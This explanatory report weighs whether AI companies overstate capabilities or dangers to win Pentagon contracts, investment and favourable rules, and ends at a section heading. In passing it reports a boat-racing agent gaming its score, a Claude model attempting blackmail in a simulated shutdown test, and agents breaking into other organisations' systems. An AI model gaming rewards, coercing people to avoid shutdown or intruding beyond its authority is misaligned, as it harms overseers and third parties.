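# Do AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do to win defense contracts and favorable policy?

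## What are AI companies accused of, and by whom?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Investors, military buyers and lawmakers get much of their information about these models from the companies that sell them. Critics on both the left and the right say these companies overstate how capable or dangerous their systems are.

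On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture is when a regulated company shapes the rules to its own advantage, often against smaller rivals. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

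He was answering *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. The essay is the text of a talk Clark had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that this time, when the light goes on, the shapes are alive. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid" of it. He gave three reasons. First, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, had found a jump in signs that the model recognises its own situation. Second, in 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which drove in circles and set itself on fire to collect points and never finished the race. Clark saw no real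 difference between that boat and a chatbot trained toward a confusing goal. Third, AI systems had begun to write non-trivial parts of the code for their successors, though he said this was not yet self-improving AI.

Clark asked for the public to force companies to publish economic data, monitor harms to mental health and children, and disclose details of misaligned systems. A suspicious reader could also point out that he expected a crisis and wrote in the same essay that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Clark made his own accusation about motive, against people who he said were spending huge sums to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

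Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. According to Gizmodo, he added on X that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. 404 Media interpreted Amodei's statement as an attempt to calm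 investors.

The exemption is a good answer to one part of Sacks's charge, since a law that spares small companies does not directly burden startups. It does not address whether Clark's fears went beyond his evidence. That is a separate question from who bears the burden of the rules, but Sacks conflates the two in his sentence.

### What counts as an inflated claim

A capability claim is a company's statement about what its systems can do now, will do by some date, or could do in the wrong hands. A claim is inflated if it is stronger than the evidence the company had at the time, whatever the motive and even if the claim later comes true. A forecast that proves wrong is not necessarily inflated, because careful forecasters are sometimes wrong too.

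Capability claims come in four kinds, some much easier for outsiders to check than others. Several examples below come from the notes to a 2025 critique by the AI Now Institute, a research group hostile to how the industry describes itself.

- Present ability. In 2024 OpenAI said that its o1 model works in a way closer to how a person thinks than earlier language models did. Anyone with access to a model can test what it does. The comparison with human thought is harder to pin down.
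- Forecasts. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave five to ten years for AI that matches humans at any task. Nobody can check a forecast on the day, but anyone can ask what evidence stood behind the date.
- Danger. OpenAI wrote at its founding in December 2015 that the damage human-level AI might do was as hard to imagine as the benefit. By November 2026 Anthropic was warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while it prepared to sell shares to the public, as Common Dreams reported in *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026).
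- Internal productivity. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Only Anthropic has the records to count this. The figure also measures a share of code, which need not match a share of the work, since people may still decide what the code should do.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it and the definitions change. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay *AGI Hype*, posted on an online forum, compares this with a later, looser OpenAI definition that requires only performance comparable to humans across a broad range of tasks. The company's agreement with Microsoft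 reportedly used a third standard, $100 billion in profits. The claim that "AGI is close" can therefore be bold or fairly modest depending on the definition, and a company that relaxes the definition makes its forecast more likely to come true without improving any system.

### Too much promise, or too much danger

Critics who say AI companies exaggerate make one of two charges. The first is that the companies exaggerate what their systems do, or soon will do, to win capital, government contracts and light regulation. The second is that they exaggerate the danger of their systems to win rules that burden their rivals. AI Now mostly makes the first charge, and Sacks made the second.

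The two accusations imply opposite motives, since a firm would oversell AI's promise to keep regulators away but oversell its danger to get them to write rules. The critics also disagree about effects. Sacks blamed frightening talk for too many state laws, while AI Now holds that talk of AGI, including frightening talk, gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of systems already in use. Both might be right about different governments, but they can hardly both be right about the same one.

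There is also some tension in officials' position when they accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger. Sacks argued against state rules on the ground that the United States is in an AI race that China could win, as Nolan recounted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). That argument depends on the technology being very powerful, since an official who thought the models were ordinary software would have little reason to fear second place. Sacks therefore had to accept most of what the companies say about AI's promise while rejecting what Anthropic says about its danger. His position is coherent but narrower than the general view that the industry exaggerates.

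*AGI Hype* makes an argument that would connect the two charges. It compares four outcomes, depending on whether AGI arrives and whether lawmakers have aimed their policies at AGI or at today's narrower systems. If AGI arrives, the consequences for the industry are unclear under either policy, because present business models may stop making sense. If it does not arrive, the industry loses some of its power if lawmakers have regulated today's systems. If they have spent their effort on AGI instead, the industry sells controllable products with few constraints on copyright, transparency or concentration of power. Only that last outcome is clearly good for the companies, so on this argument talk of AGI, however alarming, is their best bet. The argument assumes that policymakers have a roughly fixed amount of attention and that rules written with AGI in mind burden the industry little in the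 meantime. SB 53 counts somewhat against the second assumption, since it puts duties on the largest developers now, whether or not AGI ever comes.

One company could certainly do both, because claims of promise and claims of danger both assume that the systems are very powerful. Clark writes in his essay that he expects the technology to go further than almost anyone thinks and that he is afraid of it. Amodei's statement cited a Pentagon agreement to prototype frontier AI for national security and, a few paragraphs later, defended a safety law. A company's claim that its model can break into well-defended computers gives a defense buyer a reason to buy it and a legislator a reason to restrict it. A company can't coherently ask for both light and heavy rules on the same activity, but it can ask for rules that mostly burden others.

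Critics of Anthropic point to its stance on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify without paying the maker. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict these models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so limits on free alternatives would help it. But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they signed. A difference in beliefs about open models explains this split at least as well as a difference in greed, though the companies that signed may have had commercial reasons of their own.

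Warning about the dangers of AI can also hurt a company. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists what the company feared: investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Companies include nearly every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That dispute reportedly concerned its safeguards and military use of its models more than its predictions, so the company's warnings about AI only partly explain it.

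### The critics' arguments

AI Now's researchers make the broadest accusation about AI's promise. They argue that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it takes priority over every competing use of money or political effort. Because AGI is always just ahead, they say, investors keep paying for data centers, and the few firms that already control computing power and data grow stronger. Earlier sales pitches for technology had to explain how a product would solve a problem, but AGI's promoters can put off that explanation until AGI arrives. As a precedent, the researchers cite the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on ambitious military AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to meet its own goals. They also say that people who warn of extinction help the industry, because a system that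 might end the world must be powerful, which gives the United States a reason to want it before China has it.

AI Now's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That result doesn't show how soon AGI might come by other means. AI Now also exaggerates when it writes that the firms constantly put AGI "months or weeks away", since its own notes include Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years.

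Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, has applied the criticism to Anthropic's safety work. When the company amended its core safety policy, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. According to a news report carried by the AI Now Institute, she thinks the policy had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the errors and misuse of existing chatbots, whose output criminals have already used in fraud. This criticism is about emphasis, since a company could describe a remote danger accurately and still use it to draw attention away from a present one.

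*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why such promises last so long. Ordinary hype raises expectations, then fades when the product disappoints and investors leave. What the paper calls deep hype promises a transformed civilisation at some undefined future time, so nobody can verify the promise, and attention and investment continue through repeated disappointments. Because the vision is vague, investors with different hopes can all commit to it. Venture capital suits deep hype because it funds companies that have no profits yet and depends on stories about markets that do not exist. The theory explains how belief in AGI could survive without evidence, but it cannot show that the evidence is lacking. The paper more or less assumes that at the outset, when it says that AGI has no clear definition or technical feasibility. The theory also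 fits less well with claims that have a deadline, such as Musk's forecast, whose date has passed.

Writers on national security worry more about what frightened officials may do than about investors. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) criticised *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and said that the survival of the free world was at stake. Kannegieter argued that if leaders believe the contest is existential and will be over in three years, they can justify almost anything, from nationalising the labs to shutting out foreign researchers. If it will actually take thirteen years, he argued, those acts are unnecessary and harmful, and there is time for safety research and diplomacy. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising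 money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

Kannegieter supported this with a list of things that models could not do in mid-2024: multiply long numbers, stop inventing facts, or score above 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, where people averaged 84 percent. Models have since overtaken people on those puzzles, and his flat statement that language models cannot reason is now harder to defend. His policy argument rests only on the idea that governments should check a confident date from someone with a financial stake in it before they act. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known sceptic of the field, has argued for years that scaling up language models will not by itself make them reliable or generally intelligent, and that the companies promise more than the science supports. He has long favoured a rival approach that combines neural networks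 with explicit symbolic rules, so he has a scientific position to defend. He also has an audience for his books and newsletter.

A 2026 contributor to The Cipher Brief, a publication for national security professionals, distinguished what a model can do from what it can do in real operations. A model that can describe a software flaw may not be able to exploit it, and one that can summarise a document may not be able to judge whether the source is lying. The contributor argued that vendors blur this distinction and that officials base policy on controlled demonstrations. The contributor's best evidence is a test in which Microsoft researchers had models repeatedly edit a document and then restore it to its original state. After 20 exchanges, even the frontier models had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average across all the models tested was about 50 percent. This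 is good evidence about long, unsupervised office work, but much weaker evidence about tasks where a machine can verify the result at once, such as whether an attack on a computer succeeded. The contributor's firm, Shadow Nexus, sells a tool that keeps a human involved at every step, which is the approach the article recommends.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 revived and strengthened the accusation that it exaggerates AI's dangers, because its founders and backers now had a public valuation to protect. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for the conservative outlet The Blaze, compared the company's policy positions with its business. He argued that Anthropic keeps its own models closed and expensive while casting suspicion on open ones, and that it warns of catastrophe but has revised its earlier safety commitments while building the technology it warns about. A writer in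 The American Conservative made a similar argument about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, calling it an engine of competition and accusing Anthropic of wanting to "pull up the ladder behind itself".

The fit between policy and profit is the best part of this case. Wilcox weakens the case by adding material about the social lives of Bay Area effective altruists, who belong to a charity-minded movement that some of Anthropic's early investors came from. He also contradicts himself when he dismisses Amodei's warnings as science fiction but cites a simulated shutdown test to show that Anthropic is unfit to lecture anyone. In that test, a Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs. If that result counts against Anthropic, it also gives some support to the warnings.

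Critics on the left attacked the same share sale mainly over claims about Anthropic's promise. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) argued that the company's headline figures looked healthy only if one ignored the footnotes on its spending commitments. He co-wrote a report on preparing for the AI bubble to burst, so he has his own forecast to defend. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Anthropic was selling shares while warning of risks to humanity's existence.

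People who think the danger is real made a different complaint. The day before the shares began trading, a group that included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a "MisAnthropic Statement". They accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions, according to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile account by a writer who opposes both sides.

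### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an official, as Lee noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Venture investors profit when startups grow, so state rules that slow startups would cost them money. Reid Hoffman, who publicly called Anthropic "one of the good guys", also has a financial interest, as a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that has invested in the company. Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word.

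Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of these models, has the largest stake. In September 2026 he said that AI leaders who predict disaster "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, 2026). He put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at zero. Huang gains from almost any policy that lets companies build faster and sell more widely. A slowdown would reduce demand for his chips, and export controls, the government limits on selling technology abroad, keep his most advanced products out of China. He also led the letter defending open-weight models, which customers run on hardware that Nvidia wants to sell them. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* describes an interview in which he was asked about these incentives. He answered that Nvidia's success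 depends on the safe use of AI, which any AI company, including Anthropic, could say of itself.

Huang does have an argument that does not depend on his interests. He said that a company that believes its product is unsafe can decline to release it, and that if the labs really cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports his reasoning that liability laws already exist and that calls for new ones distract from applying them. The labs usually reply that a company that stops alone will be overtaken by others, which may be true, but a company that did not want to stop would also say this.

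AI Now has no product to sell, but it competes for lawmakers' attention with AI companies and with groups that warn of human extinction. Its influence grows if lawmakers shift their focus from AGI to present harms.

Some observers have tried to settle the matter by judging whether executives are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but an impression of character is weak evidence, and sincerity wouldn't settle much because sincere people often claim more than their evidence supports. *AGI Hype* concedes that nobody can present evidence about the industry's intentions, only about its incentives.

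A motive to exaggerate gives officials a reason to look for evidence from someone who does not share it, but it does not show that a claim is false. Clark has a financial motive in Anthropic's valuation and Huang has one in Nvidia's sales, yet they contradict each other on whether there is anything to fear, so they cannot both be wrong on that point.

Companies can also use true claims to sell their products. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Tom's Hardware described the labs as treating rogue agents partly as a marketing tool. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. A regulator can read that report as an admission of failure, but it can also convince customers shopping for cyber tools that the models work.

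## How much money depends on capability claims?

The best-known defense deals with frontier AI companies date from 2025. That June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the military, gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. The office wanted prototypes of "agentic" AI, software that carries out a task itself, such as booking a trip instead of only planning it. The four contracts would total $800 million only if the office exercised every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

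DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes the awards as contracts under which the government pays only for what it orders, and reports that a defense official would not say directly whether the office had ordered anything. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* instead classes the awards as "other transaction agreements", a looser form of contract that agencies need not disclose on the main public spending site. Under either description, the Pentagon may spend at most $200 million.

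The known spending is far lower. Poulson found that the Pentagon had committed $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million contract by spring 2026. Kundu reported in *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* that the Pentagon had said it would pay that amount immediately. OpenAI received more, $3.5 million, from a little-noticed contract to train U.S. Cyber Command on AI platforms. The true total may well be higher, because secret spending would not appear in these records and the Pentagon later added work to the OpenAI contract.

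Contract ceilings have also become a worse guide to spending across the government. Brookings, a Washington research institute, compared the money federal agencies had committed to AI contracts with the contracts' potential value. In 2022 agencies had committed $261 million of a possible $355 million, or about 74 percent. In its 2026 figures they had committed $7.2 billion of a possible $91.8 billion, or about 8 percent.

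### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. The site started with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified work, and the Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT. Koppelman and Spendley report in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* that the site had 1.1 million users within two months and that five of the six military branches had adopted it as their main AI platform. Their publisher's investment affiliate was betting against the stock of BigBear, a contractor that GenAI.mil hurt, so they had a reason to stress the site's success. The user count is also a poor measure of how much people rely on the site, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered everyone to log in. The site is free for its users, and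 it is unclear how much Google and OpenAI earn from it.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists eight companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The systems are meant to pull data together and support decisions, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). The Pentagon gave no spending ceiling for the agreements and did not say what it was paying, and an official said that some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts. OpenAI said that its part of the announcement referred to a deal it had made earlier in the year,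 so adding the May agreements to earlier ones may count some of the business twice.

### What the contract records contain

The Intercept sued for the paperwork behind the 2025 awards and received more than 400 heavily redacted pages, which it described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The pages are contracts and amendments, so they leave out anything said only in sales meetings. They still show that the companies' claims about AI are part of what the Pentagon bought.

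Their agreements with the Pentagon put all four companies in a position to help it decide how much of their product it needs. The companies agreed to give feedback on its plans for adopting frontier AI and to brief it on how well their models perform, on current and likely future uses, and on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, the companies could receive military test data, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for buying AI.

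The contracts, which refer to the labs' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", also schedule exercises in which the labs predict what could go wrong with coming models, so that the Pentagon avoids strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have favoured risks that serve the labs, such as an arms race. Her criticism has force because the same contracts let the labs advise on adoption. Still, it is fair to ask the labs for forecasts, since they know more than anyone else about their unreleased models. An example of a briefing that misled the Pentagon would strengthen the criticism, but the released paperwork does not include the briefings.

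The Pentagon asked for prototypes more practical than AGI, covering logistics, intelligence, decision-making and "warfighting". Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI is to place its own engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff install and use its system. One document describes "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom refuse a request. OpenAI says this was an early Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause. A buyer who worries about refusals already thinks the model can do the job,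 so OpenAI had little need to exaggerate, at least on this point.

### The awards as a share of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a Los Angeles Times column on the company's S-1. Doubling these figures gives annual rates of $2.4 billion and $32.6 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in a single year, which is a generous assumption, that would have equalled about 8 percent of revenue at the first rate and about 0.6 percent at the second.

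In June 2025, the month OpenAI won its defense contract, its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $5.7 billion. For the second quarter, the Chinese business site 每经网 relayed a report of $6.7 billion in *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026). The two quarters total $12.4 billion, or $24.8 billion at a yearly rate.

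| Company and period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.4 billion | 8.3% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.6% |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 2.0% |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | $24.8 billion | 0.8% |

OpenAI's 2025 figure is based on its latest sales, while Anthropic's averages six months of fast growth, which makes Anthropic's share look somewhat larger by comparison. All four percentages are upper limits. The Intercept gives OpenAI's deal a two-year term, which would halve the percentages. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, put the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. If the $2 million that Poulson found is all that OpenAI received, it was about 0.02 percent of that revenue.

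How much the contract mattered to Anthropic depends heavily on the date. In mid-2025, a contract that might bring in 8 percent of its revenue was worth some effort. A year later, its revenue had grown more than thirteenfold, and the contract's ceiling had not changed. The award was tiny from the start for Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### What the percentages leave out

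A small contract can lead to a large one. Security clearance is probably the best example, because a company cannot sell to classified users until the government approves its systems, which keeps out competitors without approval. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for classified systems. Koppelman and Spendley thought Ask Sage, a small firm that sells access to several chatbots, might survive competition from GenAI.mil partly because it claimed approval for secret and top secret data, which GenAI.mil did not yet handle.

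A contract also serves as an endorsement. Reflection joined the May 2026 agreements before releasing any model, while reportedly seeking money at a $25 billion valuation, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Its spokeswoman said the deal set a precedent for work across the government. Ask Sage held two military contracts worth about $60 million over five years when BigBear agreed to buy it for $250 million, or ten times its annual recurring revenue. An investor can therefore pay several times what a contract will bring in. BigBear's timing was bad, though, because the Pentagon launched its free alternative 29 days after the purchase became public.

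Later sales may matter more than the first award. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI announced its Pentagon award together with a place on the government's general purchasing list, which let every federal agency buy its products. OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal grew into its classified-network deal in February 2026. But companies can also receive much less than a contract's maximum value. Google is one of four companies on a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, but the Pentagon had awarded only about $1 billion of that after more than three years. Microsoft won an Army contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets but failed to produce an effective prototype, and the Army handed the work to Anduril, a maker of military drones.

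The evidence on lock-in, the difficulty a customer faces in changing supplier, is mixed. Five branches chose GenAI.mil over older tools, and the Navy made it mandatory. But the Air Force gave the more than 700,000 users of its own chatbot three weeks' notice to move, so switching chatbots is evidently not very hard. Anthropic's systems were more deeply embedded in military operations, and U.S. Central Command reportedly kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified work off Anthropic the following month. Leaving took about seven months, which was inconvenient for the Pentagon but too quick to guarantee a supplier years of income.

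Palantir's defense revenue gives a rough limit on all these gains together. The company, which sells data and targeting software to every branch of the armed forces, had $903 million in defense revenue in fiscal 2025, by Toh and Ayoub's count. If clearance, endorsement and later contracts made Anthropic or OpenAI as big a defense supplier as Palantir, the extra money would be good business but only a small share of revenue, equal to about 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026 and just under 4 percent of OpenAI's.

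The limit could rise if the Pentagon spent much more on frontier models. One percent of its roughly $1 trillion annual budget, divided equally among four suppliers, would bring each $2.5 billion a year. There is no public evidence of spending anywhere near that level, but a company may reasonably want to be in a position to win contracts if it comes.

### What investors have paid

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public at $83 each, and a private sale at the same price brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation includes stock options and similar claims on the company; without them it is about $1.1 trillion. The total raised is more than 500 times the ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon award.

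A small change in investors' confidence was also worth more than the award. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares to the public, so each extra dollar in the share price brought in about $980 million, nearly five times the Pentagon ceiling. The final price was $5 above the top of the range Anthropic first proposed. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the founders alone sold more than 23 million shares, which comes to about $1.9 billion at $83 each. They kept a stake worth roughly $150 billion at that price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

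OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and by the autumn it was reportedly seeking more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors were already offering far more money than the Pentagon when the defense awards were new. OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, three months before it won a defense contract with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to around $350 billion two months later, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

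Not all of this money depends on what the companies say about future AI, because some of the investors are also suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies named in the plans for the private share sale. A supplier can profit from such a deal even if it doubts the grander forecasts, as long as Anthropic pays its bills.

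Investors also look at the companies' finances. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances that month, they cut the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and a fall in technology stocks lowered it further before the sale. Claims about what AI will do were evidently not enough to keep the price up. OpenAI's pitch to investors that autumn also relied on sales figures. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company told them that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

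### Why fixed costs require high expectations

Frontier AI companies have to reserve chips and data centers years before they know how much computing their customers will pay for. Anthropic has promised suppliers roughly $500 billion under deals it cannot cancel, according to the Los Angeles Times column. Among the suppliers the column names, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, the former xAI, is due the most at $120.5 billion, followed by Google at $114.5 billion, Amazon at $110 billion and Microsoft at $44.9 billion. Google and the former xAI each won a Pentagon award of up to $200 million, and each stands to receive more than 500 times that amount from Anthropic, a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a blogger who follows the industry, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The column says the total depends on how one counts.

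Some of these deals run for ten years. If all of them did, and Anthropic paid in equal instalments, it would owe $50 billion a year on the lower count and $80 billion on the higher one. It spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $18 billion a year. Its revenue at the end of October was running at $81 billion a year. Anthropic could pay the lower amount out of its present sales and have some money left for staff and other expenses, but the higher amount would leave almost nothing. The real payments are surely less even, and some are due sooner because some deals are shorter.

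Anthropic's income is much less certain. The company told investors that many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. Its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a competitor released a better model, or a cheaper one that was nearly as good, Anthropic would lose sales and still owe the same amount for computing. To be comfortable, it needs sales to keep growing for years, so its models must take on more and better-paid work than they do now. Investors who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation paid more than 18 times the October revenue rate, so they were also betting on that growth.

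Forecasts about capability become part of the case for investment. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as resting the business on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument when he told CNBC that it makes sense to keep running losses for quite a while as long as the models keep improving, as Exame reported in *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026). That argument justifies the losses to investors only if they believe the improvement will continue.

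OpenAI now needs that belief more than Anthropic does. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 and another of $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In late 2025 it talked of $1.4 trillion in computing commitments and forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*, though its plans have since changed. But it held more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in 2026, so it was in no immediate danger.

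Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was only $693 million, and it had an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion left before the share sale. A company with that much cash does not have to exaggerate to survive the year, but it still gains from a higher share price, as do its founders and staff.

### Investors or defense buyers

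Frontier companies have a much stronger financial motive to exaggerate to investors than to defense buyers. No plausible correction for secret spending or later contracts would reverse that. This fits AI Now's argument that talk of AGI mainly keeps investors paying for data centers better than it fits the arguments of critics who start from defense contracts.

Toh and Ayoub argue that defense technology firms promote AI as the difference between winning and losing wars, and themselves as uniquely able to supply it. They say this has helped push the Pentagon toward shortcuts in buying and testing. Their main examples are Palantir and Anduril, which had $903 million and $912 million in defense revenue in 2025. The military is a central customer for such companies, so the argument that contracts give them a reason to exaggerate is strong. The former xAI is a mixed case because its parent, SpaceX,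 is a large defense contractor but built that business on satellites. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money outside defense.

Anthropic's year is a fair test of whether a frontier company's value depends on military contracts. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and left it out of the May agreements. Poulson noted that an investor had told the Financial Times that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion by early March. In November, the company made the largest share sale on record. Although a judge had overturned the label in August, and such fast growth could have hidden some lost business, investors did not treat the Pentagon's approval as essential.

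The critics have a stronger case about influence. The 2025 awards gave four companies a formal role in advising the Pentagon on how to adopt their own products, for perhaps a few million dollars. Employees' motives can also differ from their company's. A manager whose job is to win military contracts has a strong reason to oversell to the Pentagon, even if the contracts add little to the company's revenue.

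Investors pay for growth that lies years ahead, so companies have a reason to exaggerate how soon much more capable AI will arrive. The Pentagon's contracts are mostly for systems that staff can use now or soon, so sellers have more reason to exaggerate how well and how reliably today's models work.

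## What have the companies asked governments for?

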